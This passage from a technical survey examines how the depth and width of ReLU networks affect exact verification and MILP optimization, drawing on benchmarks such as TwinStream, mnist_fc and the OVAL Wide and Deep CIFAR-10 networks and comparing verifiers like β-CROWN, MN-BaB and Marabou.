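Rebuilding can take too long on larger networks, however. Bunel and colleagues also tested two convolutional MNIST classifiers, and reluBaB solved none of the easy properties within 100 seconds. Even on the smaller classifier, which has 1,226 ReLUs, one LP took 0.17 seconds. Computing a lower and an upper bound for every neuron at that rate would take about seven minutes per subproblem, although the LPs for early layers are smaller. A verifier for large networks may therefore have to keep its old bounds, even though recomputing them helps most in deep networks.

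### TwinStream

TwinStream, another of Bunel and colleagues' datasets, consists of untrained networks with random weights. Each network contains two identical streams that receive the same inputs. The output layer subtracts one stream's result from the other's and adds a positive constant m. The output is therefore always m, so the property that it is positive is always true.

A verifier that relaxes each ReLU separately doesn't account for the streams cancelling. In the smallest case, the streams are the two ReLUs from the earlier example, which receive the same x between −1 and 1. At x = 0, the triangle relaxation allows one ReLU to output 0 and the other 1/2, so the lower bound is m − 1/2. This bound is positive if m is 1, which completes the proof, but negative if m is 0.1, so the verifier has to branch. More layers add more ReLUs whose relaxation errors don't cancel, and the margin has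 to exceed the combined error to avoid branching.

The 81 problems cover every combination of three depths (2, 4 and 5 layers), three widths (5, 10 and 25 neurons in each stream), three numbers of inputs and three margins. This is a better design than PCAMNIST for studying depth, since each depth occurs with every width. But Bunel and colleagues compare the solvers over all 81 problems together and do not discuss depth and width separately.

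MIPplanet performed best, and the two verifiers that split inputs performed worst. BaBSR also did poorly. It chooses which ReLU to split by estimating how much each split would help if the other ReLUs stayed the same, which is a bad assumption when neurons' values rise and fall together. Its variant BaBSRL did better because it uses LPs to recompute the bounds of one layer after each split. Reluplex wrongly reported counterexamples to several properties.

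TwinStream's main weakness is that its weights do not come from training and, as Bunel and colleagues point out, may not represent real uses.

### A fixed number of neurons

Xu, Shriver and colleagues varied depth while holding the number of neurons fixed, by arranging 256 neurons in 1, 2 or 4 hidden layers of equal width. They also kept 4 layers and varied the total number of neurons from 16 to 64 to 256. The networks were fully connected MNIST classifiers with ReLUs, each trained 10 times. They measured how long Planet took on 100 local robustness properties.

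The table shows the five shapes. The numbers of weights assume 784 inputs and 10 outputs and leave out the constant terms.

| Hidden layers | Neurons per layer | Total neurons | Weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 256 | 256 | 203,264 |
| 2 | 128 | 256 | 118,016 |
| 4 | 64 | 256 | 63,104 |
| 4 | 16 | 64 | 13,472 |
| 4 | 4 | 16 | 3,224 |

Xu, Shriver and colleagues concluded that verification time can increase with the number of layers and with the number of neurons. The result for layers is more informative because all three networks have the same number of ReLUs, and so the same worst case of 2^256 combinations of phases. Extra neurons therefore can't explain the extra time. Neither can extra weights, since the 4-layer network has less than a third as many as the 1-layer network.

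Looser bounds are a more likely explanation. The 1-layer network has exact pre-activation bounds, so it has no falsely unstable neurons. In the deeper networks, bounds can loosen between hidden layers, although each layer is narrower. By the same average for untrained networks as before, the intervals grow by a factor of 2.8 from the first to the last hidden layer in a network with two layers of 128 neurons, and by a factor of 8 in one with four layers of 64. But the design fixes only the total number of neurons, so the number of unstable ones can still differ. The deeper networks could also learn functions that are harder to verify for other reasons.

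Depth probably increased verification time more with Planet than it would have with some other verifiers. Planet builds its relaxation once and keeps it during the search, and Bunel and colleagues found that this is a greater disadvantage on deeper networks. Depth might have a smaller effect on a verifier that rebuilds its bounds, at least on networks small enough for it to do so.

Xu, Shriver and colleagues describe their trials as opportunistic, because they looked for verification problems on which changing a factor would change a verifier's performance. For each factor, they needed only one verifier whose performance changed. The trials therefore show that depth alone can affect a verifier's performance, but not how large the effect usually is. They say they did not try to rank the factors or work out how they interact.

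In another trial, they trained one architecture 10 times from different starting weights and ran Planet on 10 versions of a property, each with a different perturbation radius. The number of versions that Planet could settle varied among the trained networks. PCAMNIST has only one trained network for each architecture, so some of the differences between its networks could come from the starting weights. Regularization and how the initial weights are chosen can also make verification easier or harder, so a fair test of depth has to keep the training procedure the same.

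### Changing several parameters together

Changing one parameter at a time can miss interactions. For instance, an extra layer might cost little in a small network and a great deal in a large one. But testing every combination quickly becomes too expensive. Xu, Shriver and colleagues therefore built a tool called GDVB, which generates benchmarks from a covering array. This is a list of settings in which every pair of values for any two parameters appears at least once. Suppose the parameters are the number of neurons, of convolutional layers and of fully connected layers, and each can be at 100 or 50 percent of its value in an original network. There are eight combinations, but four are enough to cover all the pairs:

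| Neurons | Convolutional layers | Fully connected layers |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 100% | 100% |
| 100% | 50% | 50% |
| 50% | 100% | 50% |
| 50% | 50% | 100% |

Any two columns of this table contain all four possible pairs. The saving grows quickly with more parameters. GDVB varies seven, including input size and perturbation radius, with five or six values for each. That makes 112,500 combinations before GDVB excludes the impossible or impractical ones. For DAVE-2, a network with about 82,700 neurons that steers a car from camera images, GDVB needed only 44 problems. It changes the architecture automatically, then trains each new network to imitate the original, which helps keep their accuracies similar.

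Xu, Shriver and colleagues ran nine verifiers on these 44 DAVE-2 problems and on 30 derived from a large convolutional MNIST classifier, with a limit of four hours per problem. They repeated the test on five trained versions of each network. Neurify solved the most, averaging 22.0 of the MNIST problems and 19.2 of the DAVE-2 problems. Planet averaged 7.0 and 3.4. BaBSB, which had done so well on the six-layer ACAS networks, solved none in either set. It splits inputs, and these networks have far more inputs than the 5 in ACAS.

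The effect of depth also depended on the verifier. Reluplex could handle networks with several fully connected layers but performed poorly on larger networks and on convolutional ones. Two versions of ERAN, another verifier, do extra work to refine the bounds. They performed worse on networks with many layers than the simpler versions they extend, perhaps because the refinement took too long.

A covering array is good for finding such differences, but it does not isolate the effect of depth, because problems with different numbers of layers usually differ in other parameters too. Xu, Shriver and colleagues suggest following up interesting results with a set of problems that varies only the number of layers, which GDVB can generate. They also recommend starting from a network that is hard to verify, because many verifiers get similar scores on networks with fewer than 1,000 neurons, though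 the networks in their own trials of depth had 256.

### Deep and wide networks in mixed-integer optimization

More recent evidence comes from engineering, where a trained network often replaces a slow simulation. An optimizer then searches for the input with the best predicted result. This task differs from verification but uses the same MILP encoding of each ReLU, so loose bounds and extra neurons cause similar problems.

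*An analysis of optimization problems involving ReLU neural networks* (Plate, Hahn and colleagues, 2025) reports that the big-M constants in this encoding grow exponentially with the number of layers. If a neuron's bounds are −M and M, the triangle's largest error is M/2, so this error grows exponentially too.

Large constants can also cause numerical errors, because an optimizer accepts a yes-or-no variable very slightly above 0 as 0. If its tolerance is 0.00001 and M is 1,000,000, a neuron that should be off can still output 10. On CollisionDetection, some versions of Bunel and colleagues' MILP encoding returned false counterexamples, which they attributed to the large constants. On the deeper ACAS networks, the MILP solver was much slower with the looser bounds from interval arithmetic than with those from the triangle relaxation.

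*Pruning for efficient deterministic global optimization over trained ReLU neural networks* (2026) compares networks of three shapes: deep and narrow, medium, and shallow and wide. In the largest deep and narrow network, the computed intervals reached a width of about 10^10. The shallow and wide networks had tighter intervals at every size, and a smaller gap between the first relaxed bound and the best solution found at that stage. The paper attributes the wider intervals in deeper networks to interval arithmetic compounding from layer to layer.

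The same paper also tests pruning, which removes weights or neurons from a trained network. One method of removing neurons narrowed the intervals by up to ten orders of magnitude, even at the mildest level tested. Pruning also sped up the optimization, and the deep and narrow networks benefited greatly. This fits the idea that loose bounds slowed the solver, but removing neurons also removes yes-or-no variables, so tighter bounds may not account for all of the speedup.

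*Efficient reformulations of ReLU deep neural networks for surrogate modelling* (2026), a study of power systems, found the opposite ranking, with width affecting computing time substantially more than depth. One method tested was Gurobi ML, which turns a trained network into MILP constraints. With layers of 400 neurons, it failed to solve 8 of 10 electricity price scenarios within an hour. The paper attributes this to the integer variables that extra neurons add, which can make the search exponentially longer. The paper's own reformulation was faster on every architecture tested, so the effect of width on computing time also depends on the encoding.

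These two results are compatible because the experiments hold different things fixed. The pruning experiments compare networks of different shapes but similar size, so a deeper network has to be narrower. In the power system experiments, widening a network adds neurons. Doubling the width and doubling the depth both double the number of hidden neurons, but doubling the width also quadruples the number of weights between each pair of adjacent hidden layers, while doubling the depth only adds layers of the same size. Widening a network without removing layers can therefore make it much slower to optimize over, even if a deep, narrow network of the same total size would have looser bounds.

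## MNIST networks of equal width with two, four and six layers

The best-known test of depth at a fixed width uses three fully connected MNIST classifiers with two, four and six hidden layers of 256 ReLUs each. These networks make up mnist_fc, a benchmark from the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP), so developers have run many of the leading exact verifiers on them.

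### The competition and its time limits

VNN-COMP began in 2020 as a friendly contest without a winner. According to *First Three Years of the International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP)* (2023), eight teams took part, and the problems already included fully connected MNIST networks. The teams ran their own tools that year. Bak, Liu and Johnson (2021), in *The Second International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2021)*, report that the second edition introduced common file formats and that the organizers ran every tool on cloud machines of similar cost. The contest has taken place every year since. Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025), in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)*, report eight teams and 25 benchmarks.

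The proposer of a benchmark sets a time limit for each instance, and these limits can total at most six hours. The mnist_fc benchmark has 90 instances, 30 for each network, with 15 images each tested at perturbation radii of 0.03 and 0.05. The limit is two minutes per instance for the two-layer network and five minutes for the four- and six-layer networks, for a total of six hours. The competition's counts of solved instances therefore compare the networks under different time limits. The shorter limit can only lower the two-layer network's count, so the comparison may understate how much harder verification becomes with depth.

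Teams can also tune their tools for each benchmark. The developers of α,β-CROWN, a verifier that combines backward bounds with branch and bound, used the optimizer Gurobi for mnist_fc in 2021. Bak and colleagues write that the tool first solves MILPs to get the tightest possible bounds on as many hidden neurons as time allows, then uses backward bounds for the rest before branching.

Depth makes this first stage harder. Interval arithmetic gives exact bounds in the first hidden layer, so an MILP could tighten the bounds of 256 neurons in the two-layer network and 1,280 in the six-layer network. The MILP for a neuron in the sixth layer must also include the unstable ReLUs from the five layers before it. Within five minutes, the verifier will probably tighten the bounds of a smaller share of neurons in the six-layer network than in the two-layer one.

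### What each extra pair of layers adds

The layer counts in mnist_fc exclude the output layer. As in PCAMNIST, adding layers also adds neurons: the number of ReLUs rises from 512 with two layers to 1,024 with four and 1,536 with six.

Two wider networks, one with two layers of 512 neurons and the other with two layers of 768, would make a useful comparison. They would have as many ReLUs as the four-layer and six-layer networks, respectively. They are not part of the benchmark, but we can calculate how they would differ from the benchmark networks.

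| Hidden layers × width | ReLUs | Weights | Interval growth | Multiplications for hidden bounds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 256 | 512 | 268,800 | 4 | 103 million |
| 4 × 256 | 1,024 | 399,872 | 64 | 409 million |
| 6 × 256 | 1,536 | 530,944 | 1,024 | 849 million |
| 2 × 512 (not in benchmark) | 1,024 | 668,672 | 5.7 | 411 million |
| 2 × 768 (not in benchmark) | 1,536 | 1,199,616 | 6.9 | 925 million |

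Interval growth is the factor by which intervals widen from the first hidden layer to the last, calculated with the √n/4 rule for untrained networks with Xavier weights.

The last column follows an estimate of computation from *Complete Verification via Multi-Neuron Relaxation Guided Branch-and-Bound* (Ferrari, Müller and colleagues, 2022), which presents a verifier called MN-BaB. Bounding a neuron requires passing linear bounds backward through every earlier weight matrix, which takes about one multiplication per weight. For a neuron in the second hidden layer of the 2 × 256 network, that means 784 × 256 = 200,704 multiplications per bound. With 256 neurons and two bounds for each, the total is about 103 million. A neuron in the third layer needs another 65,536 multiplications per bound, and each layer after that adds 65,536 more.

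Tripling the depth from two layers to six makes one full round of bounds take about eight times as much computation. Widening the two layers to add the same number of ReLUs increases the computation by about as much. The networks differ much more in interval growth, which is a factor of 64 for the four-layer network and only 5.7 for the two-layer network with as many ReLUs. With 1,536 ReLUs, the factor is 1,024 for the six-layer network and 6.9 for the two-layer one.

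If the wider networks were much quicker to verify, the bounds would probably be the reason. The mnist_fc benchmark has no wider networks, so it cannot separate the effects of looser bounds and extra ReLUs.

The time per subproblem also depends on which layer the verifier splits. MN-BaB keeps the bounds up to and including the split layer and recomputes only those after it. In the six-layer network, a split in the first layer requires recomputing all the later hidden bounds, which takes 849 million multiplications. A split in the fifth layer requires recomputing only the sixth layer's bounds, which takes about 237 million.

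Ferrari and colleagues therefore choose each split by dividing its expected benefit by the computation it is expected to require. In their tests on residual networks, this gave an average speedup of about 50 percent. Ignoring the computation can slow a verifier more on a deep network, where early and late splits differ more in how much they require.

### Results that combine the three depths

*The Third International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2022)* (Müller, Brix et al., 2022) lists mnist_fc among the benchmarks for several exact verifiers, including α,β-CROWN, MN-BaB, Marabou and nnenum, but analyses of the competition often combine mnist_fc with other benchmarks.

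*Critically Assessing the State of the Art in Neural Network Verification* (König, Bosman and colleagues, 2024) combines the 2022 results for fully connected networks. α,β-CROWN solved 448 instances, MN-BaB 433, nnenum 411 and Marabou 404. At most 90 of the instances in each total can come from mnist_fc, so the totals are weak evidence about the effect of depth.

König and colleagues also included all three mnist_fc networks in their own experiments. They tested 100 images per network, used the same radii for every network, and allowed an hour per instance. This design is better for comparing depths than the competition's, but their main results group networks by dataset and type of layer. On 25 MNIST networks with ReLUs and no max-pooling, at ε = 0.012, the verifier VeriNet solved 1,799 of 2,500 instances on a single processor core and Marabou solved 1,001.

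The five verifiers that ran without a GPU solved 1,913 of these instances between them, but only 42 were solved by all five. Because the overlap is so small, how a verifier's results change with depth may depend as much on the verifier as on the networks.

### A rerun with the same limit for every network

In *Stress-Testing Neural Network Verifiers with Provably Robust Instances*, Troxell, Alexandr and colleagues (2026) ran five verifiers on mnist_fc with a 360-second limit for every instance. This removes the difference in time limits, but their summary of the results also combines the three networks.

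| Verifier | Correct results, out of 90 | Mean time | Fewest that can come from the 4- and 6-layer networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| PyRAT | 47 | 162.7 s | 17 |
| α,β-CROWN | 41 | 224.8 s | 11 |
| Marabou | 38 | 211.5 s | 8 |
| nnenum | 37 | 209.1 s | 7 |
| NeuralSAT | 35 | 266.8 s | 5 |

The last column follows from each network having 30 instances. Even if PyRAT solved all 30 instances on the two-layer network, at least 17 of its 47 correct results came from the deeper networks. Every verifier therefore solved some instances with four or six layers, but the totals don't show how quickly the success rate fell with depth.

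The mean times are also hard to interpret. They count a timeout as 360 seconds, so if all 43 of PyRAT's remaining instances had timed out, its mean would have been at least 172 seconds, which is more than the mean reported. Either some of those runs ended early without a correct result, or the mean leaves them out. The same is true of nnenum. An instance missing from the count of correct results therefore did not necessarily time out.

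Hardware probably affected the ranking too. Troxell and colleagues used a server with 32 processor cores and no GPU. In the 2025 competition, α,β-CROWN ran on a GPU and came first, while PyRAT came third. PyRAT also gave 8 correct results out of 30 on oval21, a benchmark of convolutional networks, compared with Marabou's 20.

### The relative interval gap

To investigate why some instances are hard, Troxell and colleagues measure how loose interval arithmetic is on each one. They first sample inputs from the allowed region and record the smallest margin found, m. They then use interval arithmetic to compute a lower bound b on the margin. The relative interval gap is

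(m − b)/|m|,

with a tiny constant added to the denominator to avoid division by zero. When m is positive, a gap above 1 means that b is negative, so interval arithmetic alone cannot prove the property.

In the three-layer network worked out by hand, for example, the output d₃ has a true minimum of 0, and interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −2. If the margin is d₃ + 1, its minimum is 1 and its lower bound is −1, so the relative gap is 2. If the margin is d₃ + 10, its minimum is 10 and its lower bound is 8, so the relative gap is 0.2. The bound is 2 too low in both cases, but in the second it is still positive, so it proves the property.

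Troxell and colleagues also considered the difference m − b, but found it too sensitive to the scale of a network's outputs. Dividing by the margin avoids this problem because multiplying all the outputs by ten multiplies both m and b by ten.

On the last 16 instances of mnist_fc, the relative gap was at least 200,000, several orders of magnitude larger than on the other 74. Troxell and colleagues suggest that extremely loose interval bounds were the main obstacle on these 16. They do not say which network the instances belong to, but if they kept the benchmark's usual order, with the six-layer network last, all 16 come from that network.

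This would fit the way intervals grow from layer to layer. Under the rule for untrained networks, each additional layer of 256 neurons makes the intervals 4 times as wide, so two more layers make them 16 times as wide. A hundredfold difference between the four-layer and six-layer networks would require a factor of 10 per layer. That is plausible for trained networks, because standard training does not specifically keep intervals narrow.

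However, depth can't be the whole explanation. The six-layer network has 30 instances, so even if all 16 belong to it, the other 14 have far smaller gaps with the same layers and weights. The radius may explain part of the difference, as 15 of the 30 use the larger radius of 0.05. But increasing the radius from 0.03 to 0.05 widens the input intervals by only two-thirds. The output intervals can widen by more if additional neurons become unstable, though a difference of several orders of magnitude would be surprising.

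Small margins could also produce very large relative gaps. If interval arithmetic gives a lower bound of −2,000, the relative gap is about 2,000 when the smallest sampled margin is 1 and about 200,000 when it is 0.01. A large relative gap can therefore mean that the bounds are very loose, the network is close to changing its answer, or both.

These 16 instances also account for only some of the failures. PyRAT, which did best, had no correct result on 43 instances, so at least 27 of its failures were outside this group. For NeuralSAT, at least 39 failures were outside it. Most of the instances that each verifier failed to solve had much smaller interval gaps than these 16.

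A large interval gap doesn't rule out a quick proof either, since most of these verifiers use tighter bounds.

Troxell and colleagues tried using the number of layers to predict verification difficulty, but dropped it. They argue that depth makes verification harder only through effects that other measures, such as the relative interval gap and the share of unstable neurons, capture better. On this view, a deep network with tight bounds and few unstable neurons need not be hard to verify.

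### Five or eight layers of 100 or 200 neurons

Another common set of four fully connected MNIST networks varies both depth and width, with five or eight hidden layers of 100 or 200 neurons each. Some papers count the output layer and call them 6 × 100, 9 × 100, 6 × 200 and 9 × 200. Tjandraatmadja and colleagues tested their tighter relaxation of single neurons on these networks.

Their results allow two comparisons of depth at a fixed width and two of width at a fixed depth. The table below gives the time for the ordinary triangle LP and the share verified with the tightened LP, as a percentage of the images on which an attack found no counterexample.

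| Change | ReLUs | Radius ε | Mean time per image | Share verified |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 to 8 layers, width 100 | 500 to 800 | 0.026 | 7.6 times as long | 51% to 47% |
| 5 to 8 layers, width 200 | 1,000 to 1,600 | 0.015 | 13 times as long | 67% to 58% |
| Width 100 to 200, 5 layers | 500 to 1,000 | 0.026 to 0.015 | 4.3 times as long | 51% to 67% |
| Width 100 to 200, 8 layers | 800 to 1,600 | 0.026 to 0.015 | 7.3 times as long | 47% to 58% |

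Adding three layers to the network with five layers of 100 ReLUs caused a larger increase in verification time than doubling its width did, even though the new layers added only 300 ReLUs and the doubling added 500.

The share of images verified fell with depth and rose with width, but the wider networks were tested at a radius 42 percent smaller. A smaller radius gives narrower intervals and usually fewer unstable neurons, so it could account for the wider networks' higher share by itself. It may also have shortened their LP times, in which case the table understates how much width increases them. The comparisons of depth don't have this problem, because both networks of each width used the same radius.

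The triangle LP is an incomplete method, so these figures cover only the bounding step, not the full search. The closest evidence from an exact verifier is Shmuel and Katz's test of Marabou on the networks labelled 5 × 100 and 8 × 100, where tighter initial bounds removed nearly all of the difference between the two depths.

### One trained network for each depth

The mnist_fc benchmark has only one trained network of each depth, and the set of five- and eight-layer networks has only one for each combination of depth and width. As with PCAMNIST, some of the difference between two depths could therefore come from the starting weights.

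Training can also change how many images have counterexamples. An attack often finds a counterexample quickly, while a proof has to cover the whole region. If the six-layer network were less robust than the four-layer one, more of its instances could end early, and the extra layers would seem to add less verification time than they do.

The training method can have a particularly large effect. Ferrari and colleagues trained two residual networks with the same architecture, ResNet6-A and ResNet6-B, but regularized ResNet6-B more strongly. They ran MN-BaB on the first 100 CIFAR-10 test images at ε = 1/255. On ResNet6-A, it verified 55 of the 75 images that an attack had not ruled out and took 171 seconds on average. On ResNet6-B, it verified 67 of 71 and took 38 seconds.

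## A wide and a deep CIFAR-10 network of similar size

In mnist_fc, the deeper networks also have more neurons, so either could explain a longer verification time. In *Neural Network Branching for Neural Network Verification*, Lu and Kumar (2019) trained two networks, Wide and Deep, that largely avoid this problem. Both classify CIFAR-10 images and have between 6,000 and 7,000 ReLUs, but Wide has three hidden layers and Deep has five. On the best-known set of properties for these networks, most verifiers finish sooner on Deep, some by a factor of more than ten, which is the opposite of what we would expect if depth increased verification time more than width.

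### The three networks

Wide and Deep are enlarged versions of a smaller network called Base. All three begin with convolutional layers, in which each neuron receives inputs only from a small patch of the previous layer. They end with a fully connected hidden layer of 100 neurons and an output layer of 10. Wide has twice as many neurons as Base in each convolutional layer. Deep has four convolutional layers instead of Base's two.

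| Network | ReLUs in each hidden layer | Total ReLUs | Interval growth | Time per LP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base | 2,048, 1,024, 100 | 3,172 | 23 | 1.1 s |
| Wide | 4,096, 2,048, 100 | 6,244 | 45 | 4.9 s |
| Deep | 2,048, 2,048, 2,048, 512, 100 | 6,756 | 72 | 9.6 s |

Xu and colleagues report that Deep has 3,756 ReLUs, but its layers add up to 6,756, the total Lu and Kumar give. By that count, Deep has 8 percent more ReLUs than Wide.

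Interval growth again follows the √n/4 rule for untrained networks. Deep's growth factor is only 1.6 times Wide's because Deep's neurons have fewer inputs. In the last hidden layer, for example, each neuron sums 512 values in Deep and 2,048 in Wide.

The last column gives Lu and Kumar's average time for solving one LP. An LP takes about twice as long on Deep as on Wide, although the two networks are nearly the same size.

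### How Lu and Kumar chose the radii

Each property pairs a correctly classified image with a randomly chosen wrong label. The verifier has to prove that the correct label scores higher than this wrong label for every input within the perturbation radius ε of the image. The problems are hardest at intermediate values of ε. When ε is very small, most ReLUs are stable and the proof is easy, and when it is large, the verifier can often find a counterexample quickly.

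Lu and Kumar chose the radius ε for each image by binary search, using BaBSR, the LP-based verifier of Bunel and colleagues. They considered only radii at which BaBSR either proved the property or ran out of time. The time limit was one hour on the Base network and two hours on the Wide and Deep networks.

This procedure made Wide and Deep about equally hard for BaBSR, which took an average of 4,137 seconds on the 300 Wide properties and 4,016 seconds on the 250 Deep ones. Lu and Kumar repeated the experiment with MNIST networks of the same three kinds, and the averages were even closer, at 1,888 seconds for Wide and 1,895 for Deep.

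BaBSR needed an average of 843 branches on the Wide network but 417 on the Deep one. Multiplying these by the time per LP gives about 4,130 and 4,000 seconds, very close to the measured averages. The match is partly luck, because the branch counts leave out properties that some verifiers failed to solve. Each subproblem took twice as long on the Deep network, so the search for properties of similar total difficulty found ones that needed half as many subproblems there.

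The time limits had the same effect. At these speeds, before running out of time, BaBSR could solve about 3,300 LPs on Base, 1,500 on Wide and 750 on Deep.

### Later verifiers on the same properties

De Palma, Bunel and colleagues call this dataset OVAL in *Improved Branch and Bound for Neural Network Verification via Lagrangian Decomposition* (2021) and use 100 of its properties for each network. *Beta-CROWN* (2021) compares twelve verifiers on these 300 properties, with a limit of one hour per property. The table shows five of the verifiers. Each cell gives the mean time, mean number of branches and share of timeouts.

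| Verifier | Base | Wide | Deep |
|---|---|---|---|
| BaBSR | 2,368 s / 1,021 / 36% | 2,871 s / 813 / 49% | 2,751 s / 401 / 39% |
| GNN-online | 1,795 s / 565 / 33% | 1,367 s / 373 / 15% | 1,055 s / 132 / 4% |
| Fast-and-Complete | 695 s / 119,523 / 17% | 496 s / 80,520 / 9% | 106 s / 2,455 / 1% |
| BaDNB | 309 s / 38,239 / 7% | 166 s / 11,214 / 4% | 10.5 s / 368 / 0% |
| β-CROWN | 118 s / 208,018 / 3% | 78 s / 116,913 / 2% | 5.7 s / 41 / 0% |

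GNN-online is Lu and Kumar's own verifier. It solves LPs as BaBSR does, but a graph neural network chooses which ReLU to split. They trained the graph network on Base to imitate strong branching, a slow method that tries many splits and picks the one that improves the bounds most. Fast-and-Complete is the GPU verifier of Xu and colleagues. BaDNB, by De Palma and colleagues, solves the triangle relaxation approximately on a GPU and tests a shortlist of splits before choosing one.

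β-CROWN extends backward linear bounds so that they take account of earlier splits. Xu and colleagues' example of two neurons that receive the same x, between −1 and 1, shows how. If the first neuron is off and the second is on, the output is −x, and ordinary backward bounds give −1. But x can't be positive when the first neuron is off, so adding βx to the output, for any β ≥ 0, can only lower it, and a lower bound on the sum is still valid for the output. With β = 1, the two terms cancel and the bound rises to 0, which is exact. β-CROWN tunes these multipliers by gradient ascent, so it can detect impossible combinations of phases without an LP.

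All five verifiers had a lower mean time on Deep than on Wide. The difference was 4 percent for BaBSR, but BaDNB and β-CROWN were about 16 and 14 times as fast on Deep. Only two of the twelve verifiers were slower on Deep, by 3 and 15 percent, and both use a relaxation tighter than the triangle relaxation.

A few very hard properties account for much of this gap. β-CROWN timed out on two Wide properties. If each counts as an hour, they contribute 72 of the 78 seconds in the mean, and the other 98 properties took about 6.4 seconds on average, close to the 5.7 seconds for Deep. The same calculation for GNN-online gives 973 seconds per solved property on Wide and 949 on Deep. BaDNB and Fast-and-Complete were still two to three times as fast on Deep. Excluding timeouts favours Wide, because it removes more of Wide's hardest properties, but the averages show that a typical property was not fourteen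 times as hard for β-CROWN on Wide as on Deep.

The results for Base are a stronger reason not to read the table as a ranking of architectures. Base has the same number of layers as Wide and about half as many ReLUs, yet every verifier in the table except BaBSR took longer on Base. The choice of properties is a more likely cause than the smaller number of ReLUs. Base's LPs are the fastest to solve, so Lu and Kumar's search could select properties with the largest search trees for that network.

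### Why Deep was faster

The published ranges do not suggest that Deep had an easier set because of smaller radii. De Palma and colleagues report radii from 0.061 to 0.216 on Wide and from 0.061 to 0.259 on Deep, although a range is weak evidence of the typical radius. These values probably apply to normalized pixels, so they are not comparable with radii such as 2/255.

The ranges are also some evidence against a simple rule that depth makes verification harder. BaBSR took about the same time on both networks, and the largest radius was at least as large on Deep. However, Lu and Kumar trained only one network of each kind, so this could be due to what the networks learned. If Deep is more robust, its properties hold with larger margins, so looser bounds are enough to prove them.

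Using BaBSR to choose the properties explains more of the gap. De Palma and colleagues changed one part of their verifier at a time, and two of the changes reduced the number of subproblems much more on Deep than on Wide.

| Change | Wide, subproblems | Wide, mean time | Deep, subproblems | Deep, mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Better choice of splits | 67,496 to 20,324 | 524 to 247 s | 15,443 to 1,702 | 234 to 32 s |
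| Tighter bounds on hidden neurons | 21,429 to 15,750 | 246 to 248 s | 1,704 to 490 | 31 to 18 s |

The second change replaced interval arithmetic with CROWN as one of the two methods for bounding hidden neurons. It cut the number of subproblems by 71 percent on Deep and by 27 percent on Wide. Timeouts exaggerate this difference, because 6 percent of the Wide properties timed out both before and after the change, and for those, tighter bounds do not necessarily reduce the number of subproblems the verifier processes in an hour.

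Xu and colleagues found a similar pattern when they tested the parts of Fast-and-Complete separately. Using backward bounds with tuned lower lines, computed for one split at a time, their verifier was 4.5 times as fast as BaBSR on Wide and 9.9 times as fast on Deep. Without the tuning, it was slightly slower than BaBSR on both networks, even when it processed many subproblems at once.

Both results fit the idea that looseness compounds with depth. BaBSR uses fairly loose bounds for hidden neurons, which should hurt it more on a deeper network. Some Deep properties may then have been hard only because of these loose bounds, and a verifier with tighter bounds would solve them quickly. Deep's short times may therefore partly result from this compounding, even though they seem to contradict it.

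Deep's narrower layers probably helped too. They keep its expected interval growth close to Wide's, so its two extra layers may loosen the bounds only a little. Deep's expected growth is still larger, however, so narrower layers can explain why Deep was not much harder to verify, but not why it was faster.

Deep may also have fewer unstable neurons. Lu and Kumar report about 1,300 in a typical subproblem on Base, or 41 percent of its ReLUs, but give no figures for Wide or Deep. Even a count for each network would not settle the question, because the number of unstable neurons depends on the radius, and the radii came from the search with BaBSR.

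### The time per subproblem

The radius has less influence on the time per subproblem, but the extra layers clearly increased it. LPs took about twice as long on Deep as on Wide. When De Palma and colleagues replaced the LP solver in BaBSR with their GPU algorithm, the mean time divided by the mean number of subproblems was about 6 milliseconds on Wide and 11 on Deep. This was 70 to 80 times as fast as their LP version, which ran on six processor cores.

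The choice of splits can make this worse. One of De Palma and colleagues' scoring rules reduced the number of subproblems on Deep by 12 percent but increased the mean time by 9 percent. The rule tended to split neurons in earlier layers, so the verifier had to recompute the bounds of more layers after each split.

Recomputing these bounds was largely unnecessary when the initial ones were tight. When De Palma and colleagues computed the hidden bounds with CROWN only once, at the start, the mean number of subproblems on Deep rose by 9 percent, from 490 to 534, but the mean time fell from 18 to 11 seconds. Bunel and colleagues had found that outdated bounds seriously hindered verification of the six-layer ACAS networks, but those experiments used a different relaxation and much smaller networks.

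### New radii for the same networks

If the original search gave Deep its advantage, a different way of choosing radii should change the result. *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses the same three networks but chooses radii between 0 and 16/255 with a different LP-based verifier. For each image, a binary search stops at the first radius where this verifier has to split at least once. The choice of radius therefore depends on the size of the search tree and much less on the time per LP.

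The paper also introduces a verifier called Oliva, which first explores the subproblems that seem most likely to contain a counterexample. The greedy version always follows the most likely branch, while the annealing version sometimes picks a branch at random. Each verifier had a time limit of 1,000 seconds per property.

| Verifier | Base, 173 properties | Wide, 196 properties | Deep, 143 properties |
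|---|---|---|---|
| α,β-CROWN | 58 solved (34%) | 63 solved (32%) | 55 solved (38%) |
| NeuralSAT | 70 solved (40%) | 65 solved (33%) | 55 solved (38%) |
| Oliva, greedy | 154 solved (89%) | 131 solved (67%) | 92 solved (64%) |
| Oliva, annealing | 159 solved (92%) | 112 solved (57%) | 87 solved (61%) |

In the newer tests, Deep was no longer much easier to verify than Wide. Three of the verifiers solved a slightly higher share of the properties on Deep, and one solved a higher share on Wide. Mean times were also close, at 558 seconds on Wide and 552 on Deep for α,β-CROWN. Its predecessor, β-CROWN, had solved every Deep property in the older set within an hour, though it ran on a GPU and the newer tests used an eight-core processor.

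The new set also contains many false properties, whereas Lu and Kumar's search excluded radii at which BaBSR found a counterexample. Oliva's lead over the other verifiers comes mainly from finding counterexamples faster. The share of false properties can therefore change a comparison between networks too, especially if a verifier is much better at finding counterexamples than at proving robustness.

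*Adaptive Branch-and-Bound Tree Exploration for Neural Network Verification* (2025) shows that the choice of verifier can change which network has more problems solved. On its CIFAR-10 problems, α,β-CROWN solved 38 on Wide and 40 on Deep, while the paper's own verifier, ABONN, solved 75 on Wide and 67 on Deep.

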